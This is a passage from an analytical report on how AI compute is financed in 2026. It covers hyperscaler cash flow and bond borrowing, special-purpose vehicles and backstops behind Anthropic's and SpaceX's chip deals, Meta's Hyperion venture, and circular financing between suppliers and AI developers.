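Excluding Oracle, the companies had $62 billion of free cash flow over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion the year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The twelve-month total is still positive after subtracting Oracle's deficit. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so the five companies could briefly return to a quarterly surplus at the end of 2026.

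Spending at the large cloud companies is unlikely to stay at its current level. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than the $220 billion it plans for 2026. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and expects a significant increase in 2027. Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion to $170 billion, but only because other companies delivered data-center capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks these four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

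Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operating cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). This implies operating cash flow of about $1 trillion. If the bank is counting the same five companies, that is 38% above their annualized cash flow for the first nine months of 2026. If cash flow rose only 23% from that level, the shortfall would be closer to $270 billion. S&P Global Ratings expects negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for a group that also includes SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029.

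### How the companies cover the shortfall

The easiest way for the five companies to save cash was to cut share buybacks. They spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $81.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta bought none, and Amazon hasn't bought any since 2022. This freed $68 billion, but they can't save that amount again. Most of what they still pay shareholders is dividends ($37 billion over the nine months), which companies are much more reluctant to cut than buybacks.

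By June 2026, the five had also raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). FactSet calculates that new debt equaled 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and $12.4 billion from share sales. Each raised more than its deficit for the quarter, presumably to prepare for next year's spending.

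Some of the new bonds run for 40 years, so the borrower won't have to refinance them soon, but the debt will outlast most of what it pays for. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. A company that buys chips with a 40-year bond will have to replace them about six times before it repays the bond.

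Alphabet's share sale in June was the largest ever by a listed company, at $84.75 billion. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion mainly covers taxes due when employees receive shares, which Alphabet would otherwise pay from its cash.

Meta announced an even larger plan in October, worth $97.5 billion, but most of that money is still to come. About $60 billion depends on a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta expects to begin trading in early 2027. Hoffman (2026) gives the initial terms in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*. Meta sold another $25 billion of shares through forward contracts, so it will receive that money only when it settles them. The remaining $12.5 billion is preferred stock, which pays 6.5% a year until August 2029, when each $1,000 of it converts into between 1.36 and 1.6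 ordinary shares, depending on the share price (Meta, 2026).

Leases reduce the cash the five companies need up front. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that the companies don't yet record as liabilities. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which is more than four years of capital expenditure at this year's rate. These commitments will make spending harder to cut if AI revenue is lower than expected.

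### Microsoft and Oracle at opposite ends

Microsoft is in the strongest position. It was the only one of the five with positive free cash flow in the third quarter, and it is one of two publicly traded US companies with the top credit rating, AAA. However, it relies more on finance leases than the others do, which makes its cash flow look better.

Alphabet and Amazon have weaker cash flow but fast-growing cloud businesses. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud business earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so its AI spending has to pay off mainly through better advertising. Meta held $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, slightly more than its $80.9 billion of long-term debt, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure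 push* (2026).

Oracle has much more debt for its size. It owed $125 billion at the end of August and held $36 billion in cash, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. In the fiscal year to May 2026, its capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and its free cash flow was -$23.7 billion. Those figures imply operating cash flow of about $32 billion, so Oracle's debt equals almost four years of operating cash flow, compared with less than eight months for Meta's long-term debt.

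Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI, which is still losing money. Oracle's customers have signed contracts for $664 billion of future services, but Oracle has to build most of the data centers before it can collect payment. It expects only about half of this backlog to become revenue within three years, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*.

Oracle's cash flow looks better in its latest quarter than in the year before, but the improvement may not last. Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of operating cash flow on $19.3 billion of revenue. When a company takes in more cash than revenue, it is usually because customers have paid in advance or the company has delayed paying suppliers, neither of which adds to what it will eventually earn.

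At the end of October, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional outside capital through fiscal 2030. It expects positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028, but plans to add seven gigawatts of capacity by then, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Forecasts $30B Cash Flow By FY29, Helping Calm AI Capex Concerns*. At the prices Van Nieuwerburgh gives, the IT equipment alone would cost about $196 billion. Oracle is counting on customers to bring their own hardware or pay in advance, and on suppliers to give it credit, which moves part of the financing to other companies.

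Within days, Oracle started raising the whole $20 billion, half in bonds and half in shares. Its share price fell 9%, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*.

### What bond investors look at

Bond investors compare the interest rate on a company's bonds with the rate on US government bonds of the same maturity. They receive the difference, called the spread, for taking the risk that the company defaults and for holding a bond that is harder to sell.

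| Borrower | Length of bond | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 30 years | 0.60 percentage points |
| Microsoft | 30 years | 0.95 percentage points |
| Microsoft | 40 years | 1.05 percentage points |
| Alphabet | 40 years | About 1.33 percentage points |
| Oracle | 20 years | 3.35 percentage points |

The first four figures come from *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle* (Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia). Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, has a lower credit rating than Microsoft but paid less to borrow in the same week. Investors evidently want extra interest for lending to a technology company for 30 years. The difference of 0.35 percentage points would cost Microsoft less than $90 million a year on its $25 billion sale, far too little to affect its plans.

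Credit ratings matter more for Oracle. S&P lowered its rating in July to BBB-, the last step above speculative grade, or "junk". Many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, so another downgrade could force them to sell Oracle's. Oracle's 20-year bonds already pay about as much as typical junk bonds. S&P also gave Meta's AA- rating a negative outlook in October, but a one-step downgrade would still leave Meta far above junk.

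Investors can also buy insurance against default. A year's cover on $10 million of debt costs about $116,000 for Meta's debt and about $275,000 for Oracle's, based on prices in InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

Even safe borrowers can run into limits when investors already hold a lot of similar debt. Most bond indexes weight companies by how much debt they have outstanding, so a fund that tracks one has to buy more from whoever borrows most. Other funds cap how much they hold of one company or industry. Hyperscalers and data-center developers had sold more than $313 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 before Microsoft's sale, almost three times as much as in all of 2025. That is only about 5% of global corporate bond sales this year, but a few companies sold most of these bonds, and their fortunes all depend on demand for AI.

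The bond market shows some signs of saturation. Orders for Amazon's $25 billion bond sale this summer were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March. After Alphabet's sale on August 6, no hyperscaler sold investment-grade bonds in the United States for almost three months. Microsoft ended the pause at the end of October with orders for 4.6 times the amount on offer, but it hadn't sold such bonds there since 2017, which meant that few investors already held too many of them. Oracle's sale drew orders for 3.8 times the amount on offer, so even weak borrowers can find lenders if they pay enough interest.

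### How long investors will keep paying

The five can probably carry considerably more debt. They owed about $700 billion in mid-2026, roughly one year's operating cash flow. FactSet finds that, except at Oracle, their debts net of cash are well below the levels at which rating agencies usually consider a downgrade. If the five borrowed $163 billion, Bank of America's figure, in each of the next two years while operating cash flow grew 23% a year, their debt would still equal about one year's operating cash flow.

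If capital expenditure instead keeps growing 70% a year, the shortfall, projected from the third-quarter figures, would be about $390 billion over the next four quarters and $1.1 trillion over the four after that. If the companies borrowed all of it, their debt would reach $2.2 trillion, or 1.8 times annual operating cash flow. The first year looks manageable because Goldman Sachs already expects their debt to grow by $400 billion in 2027, and at 6% interest the $390 billion would cost about $23 billion a year. But the second year's shortfall is more than four times what the companies had raised from shares and bonds by June 2026.

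Shareholders may lose patience before lenders do, because a lender to Alphabet only needs the company to survive, while a shareholder needs the investment to earn a good return. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, their largest one-day drop since the company listed, although weak advertising sales also contributed. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, thought Meta's results looked pretty strong at first glance, but its shares fell after their release. Oracle's shares rose about 11% when it promised to limit its fundraising.

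Yet most of the companies haven't changed course. Amazon and Alphabet kept their spending plans in October, and Meta raised the lower end of its range. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Meta's shareholders also have little formal power, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company and the planned non-voting shares won't reduce his control. Only Oracle, the company with the least room to borrow, has accepted a limit on outside funding.

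Pressure from shareholders could grow as the cost of this year's equipment appears on the income statement. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, says investors care "so much more" about earnings per share than about free cash flow. All five companies still report profits, because most of what they spend on equipment this year will count against later years' earnings. Their 2026 capital spending comes to almost $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. If 60% of that goes to equipment that lasts six years, it will reduce their combined pre-tax profits by about $80 billion a year. Buybacks used to soften the effect on earnings per share by dividing profits among fewer shares, but the companies are now selling shares instead.

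If shareholders limited growth in capital expenditure to 23% a year, the rate at which operating cash flow is growing, and price-performance kept improving 30% a year, the compute the five companies buy each year would take almost five years to grow tenfold. With spending growth of 70% a year, it takes about three years. Frontier developers could increase their own compute faster than that for a time by renting a larger share of the chips.

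## Private credit and special-purpose vehicles for data centers and chips

Most hyperscalers now have less capacity to buy chips for frontier developers to rent, but fund managers and banks can arrange for other companies to own them. For each transaction, they set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a new company that borrows money, buys chips or builds a data center, leases the asset out, and repays its lenders from the rent. Much of the money is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make outside banks and public bond markets.

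### How an SPV works

Suppose an SPV borrows $100 million at 6% interest, buys chips and leases them to an AI developer for five years. Rent of $23.7 million a year covers the interest and repays the whole loan by the end of the lease. The developer pays $119 million in total but doesn't need $100 million upfront, and the chip supplier gets its full price on delivery. The lenders earn interest and can have the chips sold if the developer stops paying rent. Once the loan is repaid, the SPV's shareholders keep whatever value the chips still have.

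An SPV has no business beyond one lease and one set of chips, so its lenders have to assess only those. The developer's other creditors have no claim on either.

If the developer defaults, the SPV takes back the chips and sells them or leases them to another company. The developer needs the chips to serve its customers, so it has a strong reason to keep paying this rent even when it can't pay everything else. After a default, the SPV repays the senior lenders first, then the junior lenders, who charge more interest for the extra risk, and then the shareholders. Large deals often include a backstop, a third party's promise to cover part of the lenders' loss.

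### Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip financing

In June 2026, Apollo-managed funds, Blackstone and several banks committed $34.5 billion to an SPV that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* reports that an Apollo business, Atlas SP Partners, formed the SPV. The chips will draw more than one gigawatt of power.

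The lenders pay out the money in stages. Epoch AI expects about 16 payments over a little more than a year, each made as new racks of chips arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. The debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

The debt has three parts, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
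| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom developed the TPUs with Google and sells the racks, so it profits from the deal. In its quarterly report, Broadcom (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure rises as the racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it owes the A1 and A2 investors any shortfall from the sale.

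B investors charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 investors, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to investors, because A2 has both Broadcom's support and first claim on the proceeds of a sale. That claim would have made A2 the safer debt even without Broadcom, and A2 would probably still have paid less than 8.5%.

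The bound applies only to the interest rate, not to Anthropic's other gains. Investors lent $4.5 billion without support at 8.5%, but they might have refused to lend $34.5 billion on those terms or asked for much better ones.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how likely investors thought a default was. If B investors lost everything in a default and A2 investors lost nothing, the two tranches would earn the same on average if the chance of default was about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. Investors usually want a higher expected return for taking more risk, so they probably thought a default was less likely than that.

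### A default in which the racks sell for 40% of the debt

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sell for 40% of that, or $13.8 billion. All of it goes to the A1 and A2 investors, who lent $30 billion. Broadcom pays them the remaining $16.2 billion, and the B investors lose their entire $4.5 billion. Without Broadcom's backstop, the A1 and A2 investors together would have lost 54% of their money.

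The table repeats the calculation for other sale prices. It leaves out unpaid interest, legal costs and anything the lenders later recover from Anthropic.

| Sale price as a share of the debt | Proceeds | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 40% | $13.8 billion | $16.2 billion | None | $4.5 billion |
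| 70% | $24.2 billion | $5.9 billion | None | $4.5 billion |
| 90% | $31.1 billion | None | None | $3.4 billion |

B investors recover nothing unless the racks sell for more than 87% of the debt, so they are betting almost entirely on Anthropic's ability to pay. If Broadcom could rent the racks to someone else, it would do better to take over the lease, and B investors would then presumably keep receiving their share of the rent.

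Broadcom could afford the $16.2 billion. It held $19.6 billion in cash in early May 2026 and had generated $10.5 billion from operations in the previous quarter.

### The buildings for Anthropic's chips

Separate SPVs finance the data centers that house the chips. Fluidstack, a neocloud, is leasing five sites for Anthropic with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI found that companies set up for the five projects had issued about $15.2 billion of debt before construction began.

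| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

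Buildings and power cost about $13 million per megawatt at the prices Van Nieuwerburgh gives. At that cost, lenders are financing roughly all of River Bend and Meridian Arc and about 60–65% of the other three. Costs vary between sites, so these shares are only a rough guide to how much of their own money the developers have at risk.

The developers contribute things that money can't buy quickly, such as a large grid connection and permits. Using several developers also lets Anthropic and Fluidstack build at five sites at once.

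The arrangements differ somewhat by site. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to pay for finishing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is ready, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. The lease runs for ten years, and Fluidstack can extend it twice by five years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares.

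Google's promise takes effect only when a lease begins, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche of the chip financing. Epoch AI suspects that investors want the extra interest because of possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. All of the Lake Mariner debt has that support, so it has no equivalent of the B tranche for comparison.

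### Meta's Hyperion venture

Meta used an SPV for Hyperion, a giant data center in Louisiana, but in this deal the tenant, Meta, provides the guarantee. According to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*, the fund manager Blue Owl Capital invested about $3 billion for 80% of a joint venture called Beignet Investor. Meta kept 20% in exchange for the $1.3 billion it had already spent. The venture raised another $27 billion by selling bonds that mature in 2049, and the bond manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them.

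Meta's rent will cover the bonds' interest and repayment and Blue Owl's dividends. Meta can leave the lease every four years, so the lease doesn't count as a long-term liability on its balance sheet. The bonds are on Beignet's balance sheet. Bahure (2026), in *Who is paying for AI?*, points out that the project doesn't appear in Meta's capital expenditure either.

Few investors would lend until 2049 against a four-year lease alone. Meta therefore promised that if it leaves and Blue Owl sells the site, Meta will cover any shortfall on the bonds and on Blue Owl's own investment, plus a modest profit. If Meta left while Beignet still owed $27 billion and the site sold for 40% of that, bondholders would receive $10.8 billion from the sale and $16.2 billion from Meta. Meta would also owe Blue Owl more than $3 billion. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, calls this "a fixed-income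 risk with an equity-like return".

Meta can leave, but probably only at great expense. Its promise is economically close to a debt, although accounting rules treat it differently. The arrangement also costs about $290 million a year more than borrowing directly, because Beignet pays 6.58%, compared with 5.5% on a similar Meta bond.

The two structures expose different parties to losses. If Anthropic stops paying for its chips, the supplier and the junior lenders lose money. At Hyperion, even the shareholder other than Meta is protected, but all of the protection depends on Meta staying solvent.

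### Loans against chips at CoreWeave and SpaceX

Lending against AI chips started with neoclouds. CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion against its chips in May 2024, in a deal led by Blackstone. Mint's *How Wall Street lenders are betting big on the AI boom* reported that at least three such deals had together raised more than $10 billion, at interest rates in the low double digits. CoreWeave had little history, and nobody knew what used AI chips would sell for, but its contracts with large customers such as Microsoft gave lenders some confidence.

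CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expected the company to move to cheaper funding over time, but investors have since become more worried about the company. In May 2026, insuring its debt against default cost 6.65% a year, from which Bahure derives a 42% chance of default within five years. That figure is consistent with the common assumption that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, and it probably overstates the true chance because sellers of the insurance want a profit. By October, some CoreWeave bonds had fallen below 80% of face value and yielded more than 15%, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

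SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business, secured much larger debt financing. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* describes about $44 billion of senior and junior notes to fund the purchase of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. An Apollo affiliate will buy the equipment and lease it to SpaceX, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027. Investors ordered more notes than were on offer, so Apollo and Goldman Sachs increased the deal's size.

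### The $63 billion deal of October 2026

Four months after its first chip financing, Anthropic arranged another almost twice as large. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced on October 26 that a new SPV would buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of the roughly $18 billion in junior debt.

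This time, Broadcom's backstop covers the difference between the sale price of the racks and 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease. If the racks sold for 40% of that balance, Broadcom would pay 32.5% of it. Its exposure could reach $43 billion, which implies a peak lease balance of about $59 billion. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) notes that Blackstone's junior debt has no such protection.

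Blackstone is charging more than Anthropic paid in June. The debt Blackstone is buying carries a 10% coupon, and fees and a discount on the purchase price raise its return further, according to Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*. The ratings agency KBRA rated Anthropic one step below investment grade in June, and borrowers with similar ratings pay about 7% in the public bond market.

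The increase from 8.5% to 10% probably understates how much more cautious lenders have become. In June, junior lenders would start to recover money only if the racks sold for more than 87% of the debt. In October, the threshold was about 70%, so they had more protection but still asked for a higher rate. Some of the increase may compensate lenders for committing money months before the chips arrive, or for the size of the deal, since the junior debt was four times as large. The other half may sell at a lower yield.

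Higher interest only slightly raises what Anthropic pays for compute. If the senior debt again costs about 5.75%, the average rate on the whole package would be around 7%, compared with about 6% in June. That would raise the yearly rent on a five-year lease by less than 3%. A rise in chip prices would matter far more. At $63 billion for the roughly 1.5 gigawatts that Mint reports, the equipment costs about $42 billion per gigawatt, 50% more than the $28 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh's prices imply. But newer chips do more work per gigawatt, so the price of compute has probably risen less, if at all.

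The deal didn't add to Anthropic's obligations, because it had already agreed to lease the equipment as part of its $161 billion of Broadcom leases. If this total includes the chips from June, the two financings cover about 60% of it, and lenders or Broadcom would still have to provide the remaining $64 billion or so.

### When chips lose value faster than the debt shrinks

Lenders are safest when they could sell the chips at any time for more than the tenant still owes. The table shows whether they could do so for the five-year, 6% loan from the start of this section, under three assumptions about resale prices. The loan covers the full price of the chips, and amounts are per $100 borrowed.

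| Years after purchase | Debt still owed | Chips lose 23% a year | Chips lose 40% a year | Chips lose 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $82 | $77 | $60 | $50 |
| 2 | $63 | $59 | $36 | $25 |
| 3 | $44 | $46 | $22 | $13 |
| 4 | $22 | $35 | $13 | $6 |

If the chips lose 23% of their value a year, which matches annual price-performance growth of 30%, they would be worth slightly less than the debt for two years and more than the debt afterward. Senior lenders would be safe throughout, even without a backstop. But if Anthropic defaulted after one year, the B investors in the June deal would lose about half their money.

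If resale prices halved every year, the chips would be worth 39% of the debt after two years, close to the default described above. By then the June debt would have fallen to about $22 billion. If all three tranches had shrunk by the same proportion, Broadcom would owe about $10 billion and B investors would lose about $3 billion.

Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, thinks lenders undervalue used chips. He compares them to the planes of Spirit Airlines, which canceled all its flights in May 2026. By November, another carrier had received the first of three former Spirit Airbus A320s. Gray expects insurers to lend more once they are comfortable pricing used equipment.

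The comparison is less convincing for TPUs. Many airlines can fly an A320, but TPUs suit a narrower group of users. Andrew Giudici of KBRA therefore considers them harder to lease to a new tenant than Nvidia's chips, according to UA.News. An airline can also fail while demand for flights is strong, whereas Anthropic would be most likely to default if customers across the industry were spending less on AI. Few other developers would then want another gigawatt of chips, and selling that many racks at once would push the price down further.

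### Short leases, few tenants and the same guarantors

The chip leases last about as long as the debt they repay, but the terms for the buildings match less closely. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, but Meta can end its lease every four years, so bondholders rely on Meta's guarantee for most of that time. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's first lease runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips from June, so someone will have to finance new chips halfway through or keep the old ones running.

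Anthropic's chips and buildings also depend on each other. In its announcement of the June deal, Apollo (2026) said the racks would go into sites based on Fluidstack. A building that opens late could leave racks without power. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack probably could not pay its own rent, and Broadcom and Google would have to honor their backstops in the same months.

According to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, Anthropic warns that some defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately and restrict its use of the Broadcom convertible notes just when it needed them. The same article quotes Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild, who sees "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

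Broadcom's two backstops could together cost it up to $72 billion, almost seven quarters of operating cash flow at its early 2026 rate. It would owe that much only if the racks were worthless and both exposures peaked together. If both sets of racks sold for 40% of what Anthropic owed, Broadcom would owe up to about $35 billion. But Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, so Broadcom would lose a large part of its sales at the same time. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warns that the risk would grow if it backed several such deals in a short period, and Broadcom backed two in less than five months.

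Van Nieuwerburgh makes a similar point about the whole financial system. Supplier guarantees may make each loan safer for the lender but concentrate the risk in a few companies.

Insurers provide part of the money, so losses could reach people who don't know about these deals. Apollo owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products, and Blackstone joined the June deal through its credit and insurance business. Gray told analysts that some of Blackstone's insurance clients were considering selling a technology company's bonds and buying debt secured on equipment leased to the same company. They would earn a higher yield and gain a claim on the hardware, but they wouldn't spread their risk if repayment still depended on that company.

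Blackstone has about 7% of the $1.4 trillion it manages, or almost $100 billion, in AI infrastructure through debt and shares, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acepta pagar intereses del 10% a Blackstone para sostener su carrera* (2026). This investment is large enough to matter to Blackstone's clients, but a 40% loss on all of it would cost them less than 3% of the money Blackstone manages.

### How large this lending has become

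In May 2026, Bahure estimated that private credit and off-balance-sheet vehicles would supply about $140 billion for AI infrastructure in 2026, or 18% of the total cost. He calls this debt opaque because it has no public credit rating. The two Anthropic chip deals and the SpaceX deal alone now total about $142 billion. Much of that money will be paid out in 2027, so the figures cover different periods, but they suggest the market has grown faster than he expected.

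The Bank of England's figures are broader. In November 2026, it estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put the hyperscalers' total exposure at more than $4 trillion, but that figure combines debt with off-balance-sheet commitments and isn't a measure of private credit. The five hyperscalers owed only about $700 billion in mid-2026, so if the Bank means roughly the same companies, most of the $4 trillion must be leases, purchase contracts and guarantees.

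Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Some private credit funds have become more selective about AI deals because they worry about credit quality. Others want to sell part of their AI and data-center holdings because they have so much money in the sector. A fund that has reached its limit for the sector can't lend more even at an attractive interest rate, so lending could slow before yields rise beyond what developers will pay.

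### Is financing the immediate limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, citing the nearly $50 billion of debt that financed Anthropic's chips and buildings. It reasoned that larger developers should be able to finance larger projects, and that later deals could become bigger and cheaper as lenders gained experience.

This evidence comes from one developer, and most of the lenders relied on credit support from Broadcom or Google. Only the $4.5 billion B tranche, 9% of the total, had no such support. The timing also weakens the argument somewhat. Epoch AI says that much of the financing came together before Anthropic's revenue surged, but the chip deal, which accounts for about 70% of the money, closed in June. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $47 billion by then, so those lenders could already see much of the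 growth they were lending against.

Credit has tightened since Epoch AI published its analysis, so later deals are a better test of its conclusion. Lenders still committed $63 billion to Anthropic's chips and $44 billion to SpaceX's. The deals became bigger, as Epoch AI predicted, but Anthropic's junior debt became more expensive. Epoch AI's conclusion has held up so far for projects of this size.

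Financing of this kind is much less certain for the next tenfold increase in training compute. At October's price per gigawatt, the chips for the 2030 cluster of just under 10 gigawatts would cost about $400 billion, more than six times the largest deal so far. Several developers may want a cluster that size.

The supply of backstops is likely to run out before the supply of loans. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. At the prices of the two Anthropic deals, that would require $690 billion to $840 billion. If Broadcom backed all 20 gigawatts on similar terms, at about $29 billion per gigawatt, its backstops would total around $580 billion, or 14 years of its operating cash flow. Earlier exposures would shrink as tenants paid rent, but most of the five-year leases would overlap. Lenders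 would have little reason to trust a promise of that size from Broadcom.

Developers could avoid this limit by improving their own credit ratings. United Daily News reported that Blackstone told its partners it expected Anthropic to receive an investment-grade rating after listing its shares. Anthropic has since raised over $100 billion. An investment-grade rating might let it borrow for chips without Broadcom's help. OpenAI will find that harder while its operating losses exceed its revenue.

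## Suppliers and cloud companies that finance their own customers

Broadcom's and Google's backstops help Anthropic borrow from others. Suppliers also put their own money into frontier developers, and much of it comes back to them as payment for chips and computing power. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, listed such deals among the risks of the AI boom. It said companies often disclose the terms poorly, according to Quartz (2026).

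In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. According to Mint's *Is the flurry of circular AI deals a win-win*, the customer might not be able to buy them without that money.

Ordinary vendor credit is narrower. The seller lends for one purchase, and its main risk is that the customer doesn't pay. Broadcom's $42 billion of convertible notes for Anthropic are an example. They can only cover Anthropic's rent for Broadcom's equipment, and Anthropic never receives cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9% interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

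A customer can also buy from a shareholder simply because it prefers the product. Outsiders can't observe what it would have bought without the shareholder's money, but the contract terms give some indication. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps that depend on computing capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). An investment with these conditions is much closer to circular financing than a purchase of shares on the same terms as other investors.

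Many AI investors also do business with the companies they invest in. A BIS study of 1,246 AI companies found 972 investment links among them between 2021 and 2025. In deals that made up 46.4% of the total value, the investor and the company it funded also had a commercial relationship, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). The study counted the whole funding round, including money from other investors, so 46.4% isn't the share of money that returned to the investors who provided it.

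### One dollar around the loop

Suppose Amazon buys $1 of new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's cloud. Providing the computing power costs Amazon 65 cents. The last column shows what would remain if the two were a single company.

| Step | Amazon's accounts | Anthropic's accounts | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys shares | $1 investment, no expense | $1 of cash, no revenue | Nothing |
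| Anthropic rents computing power | $1 of revenue, 35 cents of operating profit | $1 expense | 65 cents of costs |
| A new investor pays twice as much per share | $1 gain on its shares | Cash from the new investor | Cash from the new investor |
| Customers pay for Claude | Nothing | $1.82 of revenue | $1.82 of revenue |

After the first two steps, Amazon reports a profit although no outside customer has paid anything. It has spent 65 cents in cash and owns shares that cost $1, so the 35 cents of profit exist only if the shares are worth what Amazon paid. If they become worthless, Amazon has lost 65 cents.

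Outside demand enters only in the last step, through Anthropic's revenue, which was $1.82 per dollar of compute in the first half of 2026. A year earlier it was 50 cents, and Anthropic needed investors to pay for the next dollar of compute.

The gains on shares can be far larger than the profits on cloud services. Amazon valued its Anthropic stake at $74.2 billion in an April filing, according to Fortune (2026), after investing at most about $13 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which an investor raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by another $50.5 billion in the second quarter. The investor is probably Amazon, since the increase roughly matches what Amazon's preferred shares would have gained when Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion.

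### How suppliers finance OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. The companies never finalized those terms. Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would probably not invest the full $100 billion, according to Lider's *Kružne milijarde*. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so this money typically returns to Nvidia through a cloud company that buys the chips.

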